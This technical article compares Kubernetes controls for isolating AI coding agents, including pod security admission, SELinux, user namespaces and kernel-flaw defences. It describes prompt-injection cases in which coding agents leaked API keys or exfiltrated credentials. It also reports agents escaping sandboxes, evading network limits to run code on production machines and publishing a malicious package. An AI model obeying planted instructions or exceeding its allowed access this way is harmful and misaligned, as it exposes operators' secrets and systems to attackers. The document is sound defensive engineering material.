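# Isolating AI agents on Kubernetes: pod security standards, SELinux, network policies, microVMs and confidential containers compared

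## What an agent pod is and what has to be contained

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or calling a web service, and the program carries them out. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, restarts them when they fail and connects them to one another. Companies that run their services on Kubernetes tend to run their agents there too. An agent that writes and runs its own code is a security problem because nobody has reviewed the code beforehand and it can do anything its environment allows.

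Five mechanisms can limit what an agent's environment lets it do: admission rules for pods, SELinux labels, network policies, a separate kernel for the agent, and confidential containers. Each prevents only some kinds of damage, so choosing among them requires some knowledge of what an agent runs on and what can go wrong there.

### Containers, pods and nodes

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, disks and network cards. An ordinary program cannot access these directly. To open a file or start a network connection, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. The kernel has full control of the machine while it handles the request, so a program that exploits a flaw in that handling can gain full control too.

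A container is an ordinary Linux process, or a group of them, that the kernel restricts in two ways. Namespaces restrict what the process can see. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, each giving the process its own version of something, such as the list of running processes, the network devices and ports, the view of the file system or the numbering of users. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a whole group of processes can use, as Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)* explains. If a container goes over its memory limit, the kernel kills it, and if it reaches its processor limit, the kernel slows it down.

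Even with both restrictions, all the containers on a machine send their system calls to the same kernel, the host kernel. *Multi-tenancy*, the Kubernetes guide to sharing a cluster, gives this as a reason why containers isolate less well than virtual machines. It adds that containers mount some file systems, such as /proc and /sys, from the host. In a container escape, code in a container gains access to the host or to other containers.

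The smallest unit Kubernetes manages is the pod, which consists of one or more containers that always run on the same machine, share a network address and can share storage. Kubernetes' *Pods* notes that containers within a pod can reach each other as if they were programs on one computer. An agent can therefore reach a helper program that holds a password much more easily if the helper runs in the same pod than if it runs in a separate one.

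A node is a physical or virtual machine on which Kubernetes runs pods, and the nodes together with the software that manages them form a cluster. The API server, the central part of that software, receives every request to create, change or delete something. In outline, starting a pod begins when a person or program sends the API server a description of it. The API server checks the description, a step called admission control, and stores it if it passes. A scheduler then picks a node. On that node, a program called the kubelet makes sure the pod runs, and the container runtime starts its containers; Kubernetes lists both among the standard parts of a node. Rules at the API server therefore act before the pod exists, and everything else that limits the pod has to act on the node or in the network while the pod is running.

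### The running example

The example throughout is a coding agent that a software company runs in a pod. When somebody opens a pull request, a proposed code change with a title, description and comments, the agent reads it and downloads the repository from the Git host, the service that stores the code. It installs the packages the project needs from a public registry, runs the tests and other shell commands, and pushes a correction to the Git host. Between steps, it sends text to a model API, the web service through which it uses the language model, and receives the next action in reply.

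To do this work, the pod needs a copy of the private source code, a token for the Git host and a key for the model API. It probably also holds a service account token, a credential for the Kubernetes API server, because Kubernetes puts one into pods automatically. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, points out that most agent pods have no use for this token.

Kubernetes can run such an agent, but its basic objects are better suited to programs like web servers, which typically run as many identical copies of the same reviewed code. An agent is a single workspace with its own files that sits idle for long stretches and executes newly generated commands. A group within the Kubernetes project is therefore developing Agent Sandbox, an extension that describes such a workspace as one object and can run it on a separate kernel.

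### Why the agent counts as hostile

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they were part of its task. It works because the model receives both its task and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. The attack is indirect when the instructions are in material that the agent fetches, such as a web page, a log file or a pull request.

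The security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tried this on agents much like the one in the example. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, they put an instruction in a pull request's title, and an Anthropic code-review agent posted its own API key as a comment. The same approach worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the stolen keys came back through GitHub, so the attackers didn't need their own server to collect them.

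Better models do help. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark of such attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% succeeded at the first attempt and 5 to 6% succeeded after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The higher figure is the relevant one for a coding agent, because an outsider who can open one pull request can usually open many.

The same account describes an internal exercise that went far worse. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's request could not detect the attack. Having people approve each action does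 not help much either. Anthropic found that users accepted roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw and paid less attention as the requests piled up.

For these reasons, people who design isolation for agents mostly don't rely on the model to behave well. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker control of every later action: "we grant the attacker the agent." Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, describes a sandbox for coding agents on developers' own computers and likewise treats the agent as the adversary, whatever turned it hostile. Red Hat gives its customers the same advice, which could help it sell its products, but the two researchers reach the same conclusion without that commercial interest.

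They make this assumption to test what would happen if an attacker chose the agent's next command, and none of them claims that agents are usually malicious. In this test, having no network route to the production database does a great deal to protect it, while instructing the agent not to touch it does nothing.

The assumption also covers cases with no attacker. For example, an agent may be told to make tests pass when the company's network blocks the registry that holds a package they need. The agent may then look for another way to get the package, such as through a different pod that has internet access or with a credential left in a configuration file. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. An agent may also delete the wrong directory by mistake.

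AI agents reached outside systems in two incidents in 2026. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that during an evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions and ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other incident, an Anthropic model came across setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, then published a malicious package to the public Python registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

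These cybersecurity evaluations gave the models offensive tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often a coding agent would behave this way, but a better guide to what fails when one does. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout says that in some of the year's cases the models exploited vulnerabilities, while in others a configuration error had left a route to the internet open and the models had been told they were in a simulation. A stronger sandbox would not have closed a route left open by mistake.

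### Five harms

What, then, could the coding agent's pod do, or suffer?

An agent could take over the node it runs on. If it installs a package that contains malicious code, that code could exploit a flaw in the host kernel to escape from the container and control the machine, including the files and memory of all the other pods there. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a skilled attacker could then use the kubelet's permissions to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster. If the pod's definition included access to the node's own disk and the API server accepted it, the agent can read and write that disk without exploiting any flaw.

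The agent could also reach other pods without escaping its container. By default, every pod in a cluster can open connections to every other pod. Suppose the company's billing database runs in the same cluster and accepts connections without a password, because its owners assumed only trusted programs could reach it. While looking for a test database, the agent finds this one and runs the project's clean-up script on it, which deletes the billing records.

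A third harm is exfiltration, in which data goes somewhere its owner did not approve. An attacker might hide instructions in a pull request for the agent to send the private source code to the attacker's server. Blocking unknown addresses would stop that, but the agent must reach the Git host, and the attacker may have an account there too. Anthropic had this problem with its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. An outside party showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to Anthropic's own API under an attacker's key. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic let the upload through because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there.

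The agent could misuse the credentials in its pod. Suppose its Git token is valid for all the company's repositories. A comment on a pull request in a minor project could then lead the agent to change the release script of a major one. The network traffic would look normal, because the change would come from the right pod, go to the right address and carry a valid token. A token valid only for the minor project's repository would prevent the change.

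Keeping credentials out of the pod is better still, but their safety then depends on the component that holds them. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, keeps the real keys in a proxy on the host. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found a flaw in how the product enforced approved destinations. After a change to a third-party add-on, keys could go to destinations the developer had never authorised. A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented this, because its isolation was not what failed.

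The fifth harm is that whoever controls the node can read the agent's data. If the company rents its nodes from a cloud provider, an administrator there with full control of the machine can inspect the pod's memory, where the source code and the model key are unencrypted while the agent uses them. An intruder who has taken over the node through another customer's pod can do the same. Limits on the agent's behaviour do not help, because the agent is not the attacker in either case. Podala Narasimha leaves this harm out by trusting the node's kernel and container runtime, which is reasonable for a company that owns its machines and trusts the staff who run them. A company that has promised its customers that no outsider can see their code may not be able to make the same assumption.

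Prasakis draws one boundary between the sandbox and its host, and another between the sandbox and the rest of the network. In a shared cluster, pods also need protection from one another and from their own nodes. The table compares the five mechanisms on all four kinds of isolation. It has no column for credential misuse because none of the mechanisms can distinguish proper from improper use of a valid token; at most, they limit where the agent can use the token.

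| Mechanism | Node from pod | Pod from pod | Outside world from pod | Pod from node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rules, which refuse pods that ask for dangerous privileges | Yes | Partly, by refusing access to the node's own network and files | No | No |
| SELinux labels, which decide what each process may touch | Yes | Files and processes | No | No |
| Network policies, which list permitted connections | No | Connections | Connections | No |
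| A separate kernel, through gVisor or a microVM | Yes | Attacks through the shared kernel | No | No |
| Confidential containers, which encrypt the pod's memory | Yes, through their virtual machine | Attacks through the shared kernel | No | Yes |

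## Pod Security Standards and the privileges a pod may ask for

Admission rules, the first of the five mechanisms, limit what a pod's specification may contain. The specification lists the pod's containers and their settings. Some settings remove a container's normal isolation. For example, one line gives the pod the node's network, and another gives it the node's disk. The Pod Security Standards define three levels of limits on the specification. Privileged allows everything. Baseline blocks the known ways for a pod to gain extra privileges but accepts most ordinary programs. Restricted adds further hardening, and many programs need changes to run under it.

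The API server checks the specification once, before the pod exists, and doesn't monitor the pod afterwards. On the node, the container runtime passes the settings to the kernel, which enforces them each time the agent attempts an action. According to Kubernetes, the node's operating system must enable seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux (Linux features that restrict programs) before a pod can use them, so an SELinux setting has no effect on a node where SELinux is off.

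The check also doesn't examine the container image or the code in it, so it doesn't stop a malicious package. It mostly catches mistakes by the people who write specifications, such as a privileged setting copied from a tutorial. It matters more if the agent has permission to create pods, because a hijacked agent could then request a second pod with access to the node's disk.

### What Baseline and Restricted refuse

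Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines the two stricter levels as lists of fields and the values each may take. These are the most important ones for an agent:

| Field | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| `hostNetwork`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC` | Unset or false | Unset or false |
| `privileged` | Unset or false | Unset or false |
| Volumes | Any type except `hostPath` | Eight types, including `emptyDir`, `persistentVolumeClaim` and `secret` |
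| Capabilities | May add any of 13 | Must drop all; may add back `NET_BIND_SERVICE` |
| `seccompProfile` | Unset, `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` | `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` |
| `runAsNonRoot` | No rule | True |
| `runAsUser` | No rule | Unset or any number but 0 |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation` | No rule | False |

The three host fields replace the pod's separate view of the system with the node's own. With `hostNetwork`, the coding agent could reach services that accept connections only from the node itself. On a node that runs the cluster's management software, a pod with `hostNetwork` "is effectively root on the cluster", according to OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's OpenShift. With `hostPID`, the agent could see every process on the node, and `hostIPC` would let it use memory that the node's programs share with one another.

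A privileged container keeps almost none of its isolation and can use the node's devices, including its disks. A `hostPath` volume gives a pod one directory of the node's disk, which can be just as dangerous, depending on the directory. Coding agents are likely to run into the rule against `hostPath` volumes, because a common way to let a container build images is to mount the node's container runtime socket into it. Anyone who can use that socket can start a privileged container.

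Linux divides the powers of root into capabilities. For example, `NET_ADMIN` allows changes to network settings, and `SYS_ADMIN` allows mounting file systems and many other operations. Baseline limits only the capabilities a pod adds, so a container keeps whatever its runtime grants by default. On some runtimes, an agent could use these defaults to forge network packets and impersonate other machines. Restricted removes the defaults too, and running a test suite rarely requires any of them.

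Seccomp is a filter on the system calls a process may make. `RuntimeDefault` selects the filter that comes with the container runtime, and `Localhost` selects one that an administrator has put on the node. Docker's default filter, for instance, blocks calls that restart the machine or move a process into another namespace. With such a filter, malicious code in the coding agent's pod has fewer parts of the host kernel to attack. Baseline accepts a pod that doesn't mention seccomp, and on a node with standard settings that pod has no filter.

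The rules about root limit the damage after an escape. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the kernel treats a process running as root in a container as root on the host, so an agent that escapes as root controls the node. Restricted therefore requires a non-root user, and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` keeps the agent from becoming root later. This setting makes the kernel ignore the flag that lets some programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's rights.

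The volume rule in Restricted stops a pod from connecting directly to a storage server named in its specification, and allows only volume types that the cluster manages. These include `secret` volumes, which hold passwords and keys. A pod can mount any secret in its own namespace, so agents shouldn't share a namespace with programs whose credentials they must not see.

Baseline also forbids ports on the node's own address, unsafe kernel settings, and attempts to turn off AppArmor or expose hidden parts of `/proc`, and it permits only four SELinux types. Since version 1.34 it also forbids health checks that name another host. The kubelet runs those checks from the node, so without this rule a pod specification could make the kubelet contact an address that the pod can't reach.

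### Turning the standards on

A Kubernetes namespace is a named group of objects in a cluster, and has nothing to do with the Linux namespaces that isolate containers. Pod Security Admission, the part of the API server that applies the standards, reads labels on the namespace. A namespace for agents could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: agents
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
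    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.36
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn-version: latest
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit-version: latest
```

In `enforce` mode, the API server rejects a pod that breaks the rules. In the other two modes it accepts the pod, but `warn` sends a warning to whoever submitted it and `audit` records the violation in the audit log. Each mode can use a different level and a different version of the rules. Pinning `enforce` to a version prevents a cluster upgrade from blocking pods that used to run, but new rules don't apply until somebody changes the label. For example, a namespace pinned to version 1.33 doesn't get the rule about health checks. Leaving `warn` at `latest`, as above, shows what a newer version would reject.

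For a namespace already in use, it is safer to set `warn` and `audit` first, fix what they report, and then set `enforce`. Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* recommends a trial run of the label change, which lists the existing pods that would violate it:

```
kubectl label --dry-run=server --overwrite ns agents \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=restricted
```

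Those pods keep running with their old privileges after the label is set for real, until somebody replaces them. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Pod Security Standards and Admission* shows this in a walk-through on version 1.36.

A namespace without Pod Security labels accepts any pod unless the administrator has set a cluster-wide default in the API server's configuration. Some distributions come with such a default, such as Talos Linux, which enforces Baseline everywhere except in the namespace for system components. Labels override the default, so anyone with permission to edit a namespace can lower its level, and an agent's account shouldn't have that permission.

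The same file can exempt users, namespaces or RuntimeClasses, and an exempt request skips all three modes. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* warns against exempting the service accounts of controllers, the built-in programs that create most pods, because that would also exempt everyone who can create a Deployment. An exemption for a RuntimeClass, for example to loosen the rules for agents in microVMs, applies in every namespace, and anyone who can create a pod can claim it by naming that RuntimeClass.

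A rejection also appears in a different place when a controller creates the pod. If somebody submits a bare pod that breaks the rules, the command fails with an error that lists each forbidden field. Most teams instead submit a Deployment, which tells Kubernetes to keep a number of copies of a pod running. `enforce` doesn't apply to the Deployment itself, so the command succeeds, perhaps with a warning. The API server then rejects each pod the controller tries to create, leaving a Deployment with no running pods. Broadcom tells its customers to check the ReplicaSet, the object through which a Deployment creates its pods. It shows 0 pods, and `kubectl describe replicaset` shows a `FailedCreate` event with the reason. Teams that use Agent Sandbox can expect something similar, because a controller creates the pod there too.

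### The coding agent's specification

The following specification passes at Restricted level. The comments mark the lines that Restricted doesn't require.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
spec:
  serviceAccountName: coding-agent       # extra
  automountServiceAccountToken: false    # extra
  runtimeClassName: gvisor               # extra
  securityContext:
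    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 1000
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.internal/coding-agent:1.0
    env:
    - name: HOME
      value: /workspace
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true       # extra
    resources:                           # extra
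      limits:
        cpu: "2"
        memory: 4Gi
        ephemeral-storage: 10Gi
    volumeMounts:
    - name: workspace
      mountPath: /workspace
    - name: tmp
      mountPath: /tmp
  volumes:
  - name: workspace
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 8Gi
  - name: tmp
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 1Gi
```

The `runAsUser` line prevents a common failure. Many images run as root by default. With `runAsNonRoot: true` alone, a pod using such an image passes admission because the API server doesn't inspect the image, but the kubelet then won't start the container. In a demonstration by Kubernetes, the pod stayed in the `CreateContainerConfigError` state until its author set a nonzero user ID.

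### What Restricted leaves out

A pod can satisfy Restricted and still hold a credential for the cluster, change its own program files, use up the node's memory and make all its system calls to the host kernel.

The line `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the service account token out of the pod. Without this line, injected code can read the token from a file and send requests to the API server as the pod's service account. Role-based access control (RBAC), which sets each account's permissions in the Kubernetes API, determines what those requests can do. The default account in a namespace can usually do very little, but if somebody gives it more permissions to make another program work, code injected into any pod that holds its token can use them too. The coding agent doesn't need the Kubernetes API, so it should have its own service account, with no permissions and no token in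 the pod.

Some agents do need the API, for example to investigate failed deployments. Podala Narasimha recommends limiting these agents to single namespaces and, by default, to read-only access. Even then, he excludes running commands in other pods, reading secrets, issuing tokens for service accounts and changing the RBAC rules, because each leads directly to greater privileges. Permission to create pods should also be excluded, since a new pod can mount the namespace's secrets and run under any of its service accounts.

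A read-only root filesystem protects the agent's own program. The agent runs as user 1000, so it can't overwrite system files, which belong to root, but its own program files often belong to user 1000. If they are writable, injected code can change them, for example to remove the step that logs each command. The agent can still write to the two volumes in the specification, so it can download a program to its workspace and run it there. *Kubernetes 1.37* (Jimenez Cerrada, 2026) describes a new option that prevents programs from being run from a chosen volume, and suggests it for `/tmp`. The option is at an early stage and off by default, and it wouldn't suit the workspace, where the agent has to run the tests it has just compiled.

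Without resource limits, a test with a memory leak can use up memory until the node runs short and the kernel starts killing processes in other pods, and an agent that downloads too much can fill the node's disk. A pod's specification can't limit the number of processes, so an administrator has to set that limit on the kubelet. Otherwise, a script that keeps starting copies of itself can make the node unusable.

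A pod without a `runtimeClassName` normally runs as an ordinary container on the host kernel. Podala Narasimha considers this too weak for agents that execute generated code.

Pod Security Admission can't require any of these extra lines, and nobody can add rules to it. Administrators can write their own conditions for objects with Kubernetes' ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. For example, a one-line condition can require every pod in the `agents` namespace to name a certain RuntimeClass. Without such a policy, every author has to remember to add the extra lines.

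### User namespaces for agents that need root

The ban on root can prevent a coding agent from installing system packages, because `apt` and `yum` write to directories that belong to root. The agent can usually still install packages for a programming language into its own directory. If the team knows which system packages a project needs, it can build them into the image, but an agent that has to find out as it works needs to be root, at least inside its container.

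A user namespace makes this possible. The container has its own numbering of users, and the kernel translates each number to another one on the node. A pod asks for this with the line `hostUsers: false`, which became a stable feature in Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026. Kubernetes' *Use a User Namespace With a Pod* gives an example of the translation as the kernel shows it inside a container:

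```
0  833617920  65536
```

The three numbers mean that user 0 in the container is user 833617920 on the node, and that the mapping covers 65,536 users. User 1000 in the container is user 833618920 on the node. The next pod gets a different range, which could begin at 833683456. The kubelet gives pods on the same node ranges that don't overlap, and it never assigns IDs below 65536, where the node's own users normally are. If the agent escapes from its container as root, it runs on the node as a user that owns nothing there or in other pods.

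Files on volumes used to be the main obstacle to user namespaces. Root in the container, running as user 833617920 on the host, would not have owned files that belong to user 0 on disk, so the kubelet had to change the owner of every file before the pod could start, which took a very long time on large volumes. ID-mapped mounts solved this by having the kernel translate the owners when it mounts the volume, leaving the files on disk unchanged. As a result, a user namespace does not protect the files on a volume that the pod can mount. Root in the container can write to root's files there, even on a `hostPath` volume, so the ban on `hostPath` volumes is still necessary.

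Because root in such a pod isn't root on the node, Pod Security Admission stops checking `runAsNonRoot` and `runAsUser` when a specification contains `hostUsers: false`. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* states that tools like `apt` and `yum` then work normally. At Restricted level they may not, because the pod must still drop all capabilities. `apt`, for instance, switches to a less privileged user for downloads, which needs `SETUID` and `SETGID`, and many packages change the owners of files. An agent that installs system packages will probably need a separate namespace at Baseline level and settings like these, with a writable root filesystem:

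```yaml
spec:
  hostUsers: false
  securityContext:
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.internal/coding-agent:1.0
    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 0
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
        add: ["CHOWN", "DAC_OVERRIDE", "FOWNER", "SETGID", "SETUID"]
```

Baseline would also accept the pod without `hostUsers: false`, and the agent would then be real root on the node if it escaped. The namespace therefore needs a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy with the condition `has(object.spec.hostUsers) && object.spec.hostUsers == false`.

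In practice, user namespaces require a node with Linux 6.3 or later and a recent container runtime, such as containerd 2.0. Pods that use them can't mount NFS network storage, use the node's network or access a disk device directly. The kubelet can also run in a user namespace, which helps protect the machine if code escapes from a container. Jimenez Cerrada notes that this option has existed in an early form since Kubernetes 1.22 and moved to beta in 1.37.

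### Flaws in the host kernel

The host kernel enforces all of these settings, so they fail if an attacker can take control of it. In spring 2026, researchers disclosed four serious Linux flaws in about two weeks. All four let a process gain root privileges by altering the kernel's in-memory copies of files that the process should only be able to read.

Red Hat tested one of the four, a flaw in networking code, on OpenShift with an unpatched kernel. In a pod with default settings, the attack failed almost immediately because it had to create a user namespace to gain capabilities, and the pod couldn't create one. When the tester made the pod privileged and removed the seccomp filter, that step worked, but SELinux blocked a later one. Red Hat sells OpenShift, and this was one attack on one flaw. Still, the result shows that pod settings help against kernel flaws by keeping the attacker away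 from some of the flawed code, and that they can do little once the attacker reaches it.

Another of the flaws was in the kernel's cryptographic interface, which Docker's default seccomp filter didn't block containers from using until Docker added a rule. Seccomp can check a system call's number and direct arguments, but not data elsewhere in memory that an argument points to. One old system call combines many network operations under a single number and passes their details through such a pointer, so seccomp couldn't block only the operations that reach the cryptographic interface. Docker at first blocked the whole call, which broke 32-bit programs, and then moved the rule to AppArmor, which checks the operation inside the kernel. The protection that `RuntimeDefault` provides therefore depends on the installed version of the runtime.

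According to Kubernetes, several flaws rated high or critical didn't work against pods that used user namespaces. Red Hat also used the cryptographic flaw to try to escape as root from inside a user namespace. The usual methods all failed, though Red Hat cautions that a pod deployed by an administrator in the default namespace might have behaved differently. But a user namespace can also increase the risk. A capability such as `NET_ADMIN` has no power over the node when it is confined to a user namespace, yet it still lets the agent call networking code in the host kernel that it otherwise couldn't reach. The networking flaw that Red Hat tested needed exactly that kind of access. Agents should get only the few capabilities that package installation requires.

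For its Kubernetes service, Microsoft recommends the built-in Linux protections, but advises trusting only a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to isolate hostile programs that belong to different customers. A coding agent that may execute an attacker's commands is close to being a hostile program, even if all the agents belong to one company.

### Checking that the settings are in force

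Three commands test the cluster's side:

```
kubectl get namespaces --selector='!pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce'
kubectl -n agents run test --dry-run=server --image=busybox --privileged
kubectl auth can-i --list -n agents \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:coding-agent
```

The first lists namespaces that have no `enforce` label, and `agents` shouldn't be among them. The second tries to create a privileged pod as a dry run and should fail with a "Forbidden" error. The third lists what the agent's account may do, which should be only the few basic requests that every account can make. The API server's `pod_security_exemptions_total` counter rises whenever an exemption lets a request skip the checks.

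Other commands have to run inside the pod, because only the kernel can show what it enforces. An ordinary container with the specification above should give the results in the comments. gVisor runs these commands against its own kernel, so some values will differ.

```
id -u                              # 1000
grep CapEff /proc/self/status      # 0000000000000000: no capabilities
grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status  # 1: no privilege escalation
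grep Seccomp: /proc/self/status    # 2: a filter is active
touch /test                        # fails: read-only file system
ls /var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io  # fails: no token
cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max      # 4294967296, which is 4Gi
```

In a pod with a user namespace, the output of `cat /proc/self/uid_map` should end in 65536, unless an administrator has changed the size of the ranges. The same command on the node shows a larger number.

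OpenShift mostly controls pod privileges with security context constraints (SCCs), which are older than the Pod Security Standards. Administrators grant an SCC to users or service accounts instead of labelling a namespace, and OpenShift fills in settings that a pod specification leaves out. The default SCC, `restricted-v2`, drops all capabilities, sets the runtime's seccomp filter and assigns the pod a high user ID, 1000690000 in an example from Red Hat. Like the Restricted level, it doesn't require a read-only root filesystem, but an administrator can write a stricter SCC that does. Agents that need to run their own container engine can use the `nested-container` SCC, which requires a user namespace.

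Pod Security Admission also runs on OpenShift, but by default it only warns and audits. Its warnings can be misleading because they are based on the Deployment as written, before OpenShift fills in the missing settings. In an example from Red Hat's *Fixing PodSecurity Admission warnings for deployments*, a new Deployment triggers a warning listing four violations, although its pod then runs under `restricted-v2`. The reliable check is the `openshift.io/scc` annotation on the running pod, which names the SCC that admitted it. If the annotation on the coding agent's pod is `anyuid` or `privileged`, somebody has given the agent's account, or the person who created the pod, more permissions than the default.

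## SELinux labels on processes and files

SELinux is a part of the Linux kernel that limits which files and processes a program can reach. Linux normally decides this by ownership. A file's owner chooses who else can read it, and root can read everything. SELinux adds a second check. Every process and every file has a label, and the kernel allows a process to act on a file only if the SELinux policy permits that action for their two labels. The policy applies to root too, so if the coding agent escapes from its container as root, it passes almost every ownership check on the node but is still restricted by its container's label.

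### Types and what container_t may touch

The label of a running agent might look like this:

```
system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c100,c200
```

A container process's label, such as `system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c100,c200`, has four parts: a user, a role, a type and a level. The user and role, `system_u` and `system_r`, are the same for nearly all containers and rarely matter here. The type, `container_t`, identifies the kind of process. The level is everything after the type, `s0:c100,c200`. It consists of a sensitivity, which is always `s0` under the usual policy, and a set of categories. A file's label has the same form, typically with `object_r` as the role and `container_file_t` as the type.

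SELinux's type enforcement policy lists what each process type may do to each file type, and the kernel refuses everything else. Daniel Walsh of Red Hat wrote the first such policy for containers before Docker existed, and most systems that combine containers with SELinux use a version of it. Under this policy, a process of type `container_t` may read, write and run files of type `container_file_t`. It may also read and run the node's programs in `/usr`, which lets administrators share them with containers, but it can't change them. The policy therefore stops an escaped agent from writing to `/usr`, `/root` or `/var`, unless somebody has labelled the files there `container_file_t`.

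Privileged containers are an exception. They run as `spc_t` ("super privileged container"). According to *KEP-1710*, a Kubernetes design document about SELinux and storage, SELinux lets containers with this type reach any file on the host or in another container. Baseline forbids privileged pods and pods that request `spc_t` by name.

The type names depend on the distribution. Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and related distributions use `container_t`, while the equivalent type in Debian's SELinux policy is `svirt_lxc_net_t`.

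### Categories and two agents on one node

Type enforcement can't protect one agent from another, because both run as `container_t` and their files have the same type, `container_file_t`. Giving every container its own type would also require a new file type for each, which Red Hat considers unmanageable. SELinux instead separates containers by category, a scheme called multi-category security (MCS). There are 1,024 categories, `c0` to `c1023`, and their numbers serve only to tell containers apart. The container runtime normally assigns each new container a random pair of categories, out of 523,776 possible pairs.

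A process can access a file only if the process has every category that the file has. Suppose agent A works on the company's payment code with the categories `c100,c200`, and agent B works on a customer's project with `c100,c300`. They happen to share one number. The table shows what each can read:

| File | Type and level | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | `container_file_t:s0:c100,c200` | Yes | No, lacks `c200` |
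| Customer's project | `container_file_t:s0:c100,c300` | No, lacks `c300` | Yes |
| File with one category | `container_file_t:s0:c100` | Yes | Yes |
| Package cache without categories | `container_file_t:s0` | Yes | Yes |
| Home directory on the node | `user_home_t:s0` | No, wrong type | No, wrong type |

A process must have every category on a file's label to access the file, so two containers can have a category in common without sharing any files. For example, agent A can't read the customer's project even though both labels contain `c100`.

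Every container passes the category check for a file without categories, so only the file's type can still keep a container out. This is useful for container images, since many containers can read one copy of an image, but it is risky for anything writable. If the package cache in the table has the type `container_file_t` and no categories, SELinux would let a hijacked agent A put a malicious package there and let agent B install it.

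A process with no categories can't read either agent's code. The container runtime has all 1,024 categories because it must set up and clean up every container.

Even without categories, agent A normally can't see agent B's files, because each container has its own view of the file system. Categories matter if agent A escapes to the node, or if somebody mounts the same storage in both pods. They also keep agent A from interfering with agent B's processes. They don't stop agent A from connecting to agent B over the network, which Red Hat notes is the only way containers with different categories can communicate.

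### Escapes that SELinux stopped

SELinux's clearest success was against CVE-2019-5736, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2019 in runc, the program that most container runtimes use to start containers. The flaw let a process in a container overwrite runc on the node and take over the machine. Red Hat reported that SELinux blocked the attack wherever it was in enforcing mode and the runtime gave containers their labels. The runc file has its own type, `container_runtime_exec_t`, and `container_t` has no permission to write to it.

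The attack did work on some machines where SELinux was active, because SELinux didn't confine their containers. Docker's community edition didn't label its containers unless an administrator turned on an option, and neither did a Fedora package built from the same code. Running the container as an ordinary user or in a user namespace would also have stopped the attack, so SELinux mattered mainly for containers that ran as root on the node.

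Red Hat also lists five container escapes from 2015 and 2016 that SELinux blocked. The list comes from the policy's author, who works for a company that sells SELinux-based systems, and it contains only successes. But the claim is plausible because the flaws gave a container access to files or settings on the host, and type enforcement checks access to files.

### When the label itself is wrong

SELinux can only enforce the label that a process actually has, and the runtime writes that label while it starts the container. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three flaws in runc that each allowed a full escape. One of them, CVE-2025-52881, let an attacker misdirect runc's own writes to the kernel, including the one that sets the label. In the milder form of the attack, the container's process never received its label and ran without its proper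 confinement. In the full form, the attacker used runc's privileges to change the host kernel's settings.

Neither SELinux nor AppArmor, which some distributions use instead, stops the full form. The write comes from runc, which needs broad privileges to set up containers, so the policy has to allow much of what it does. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881* repeats this assessment and rates the flaw as important. If the other two flaws were used alone, SELinux's default policy would have blocked one and the default AppArmor profile would have blocked the other. But an attacker who combined either of them with CVE-2025-52881 could first remove the label and then escape.

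All three attacks require control over what a container mounts when it starts. The coding agent's pod runs a fixed image with a specification that the company wrote, so a command injected into the running pod doesn't provide that control. But Sarai warns that a Dockerfile, the file that defines how to build an image, can contain the necessary instructions. If the agent builds images from pull requests, an outsider can supply the Dockerfile.

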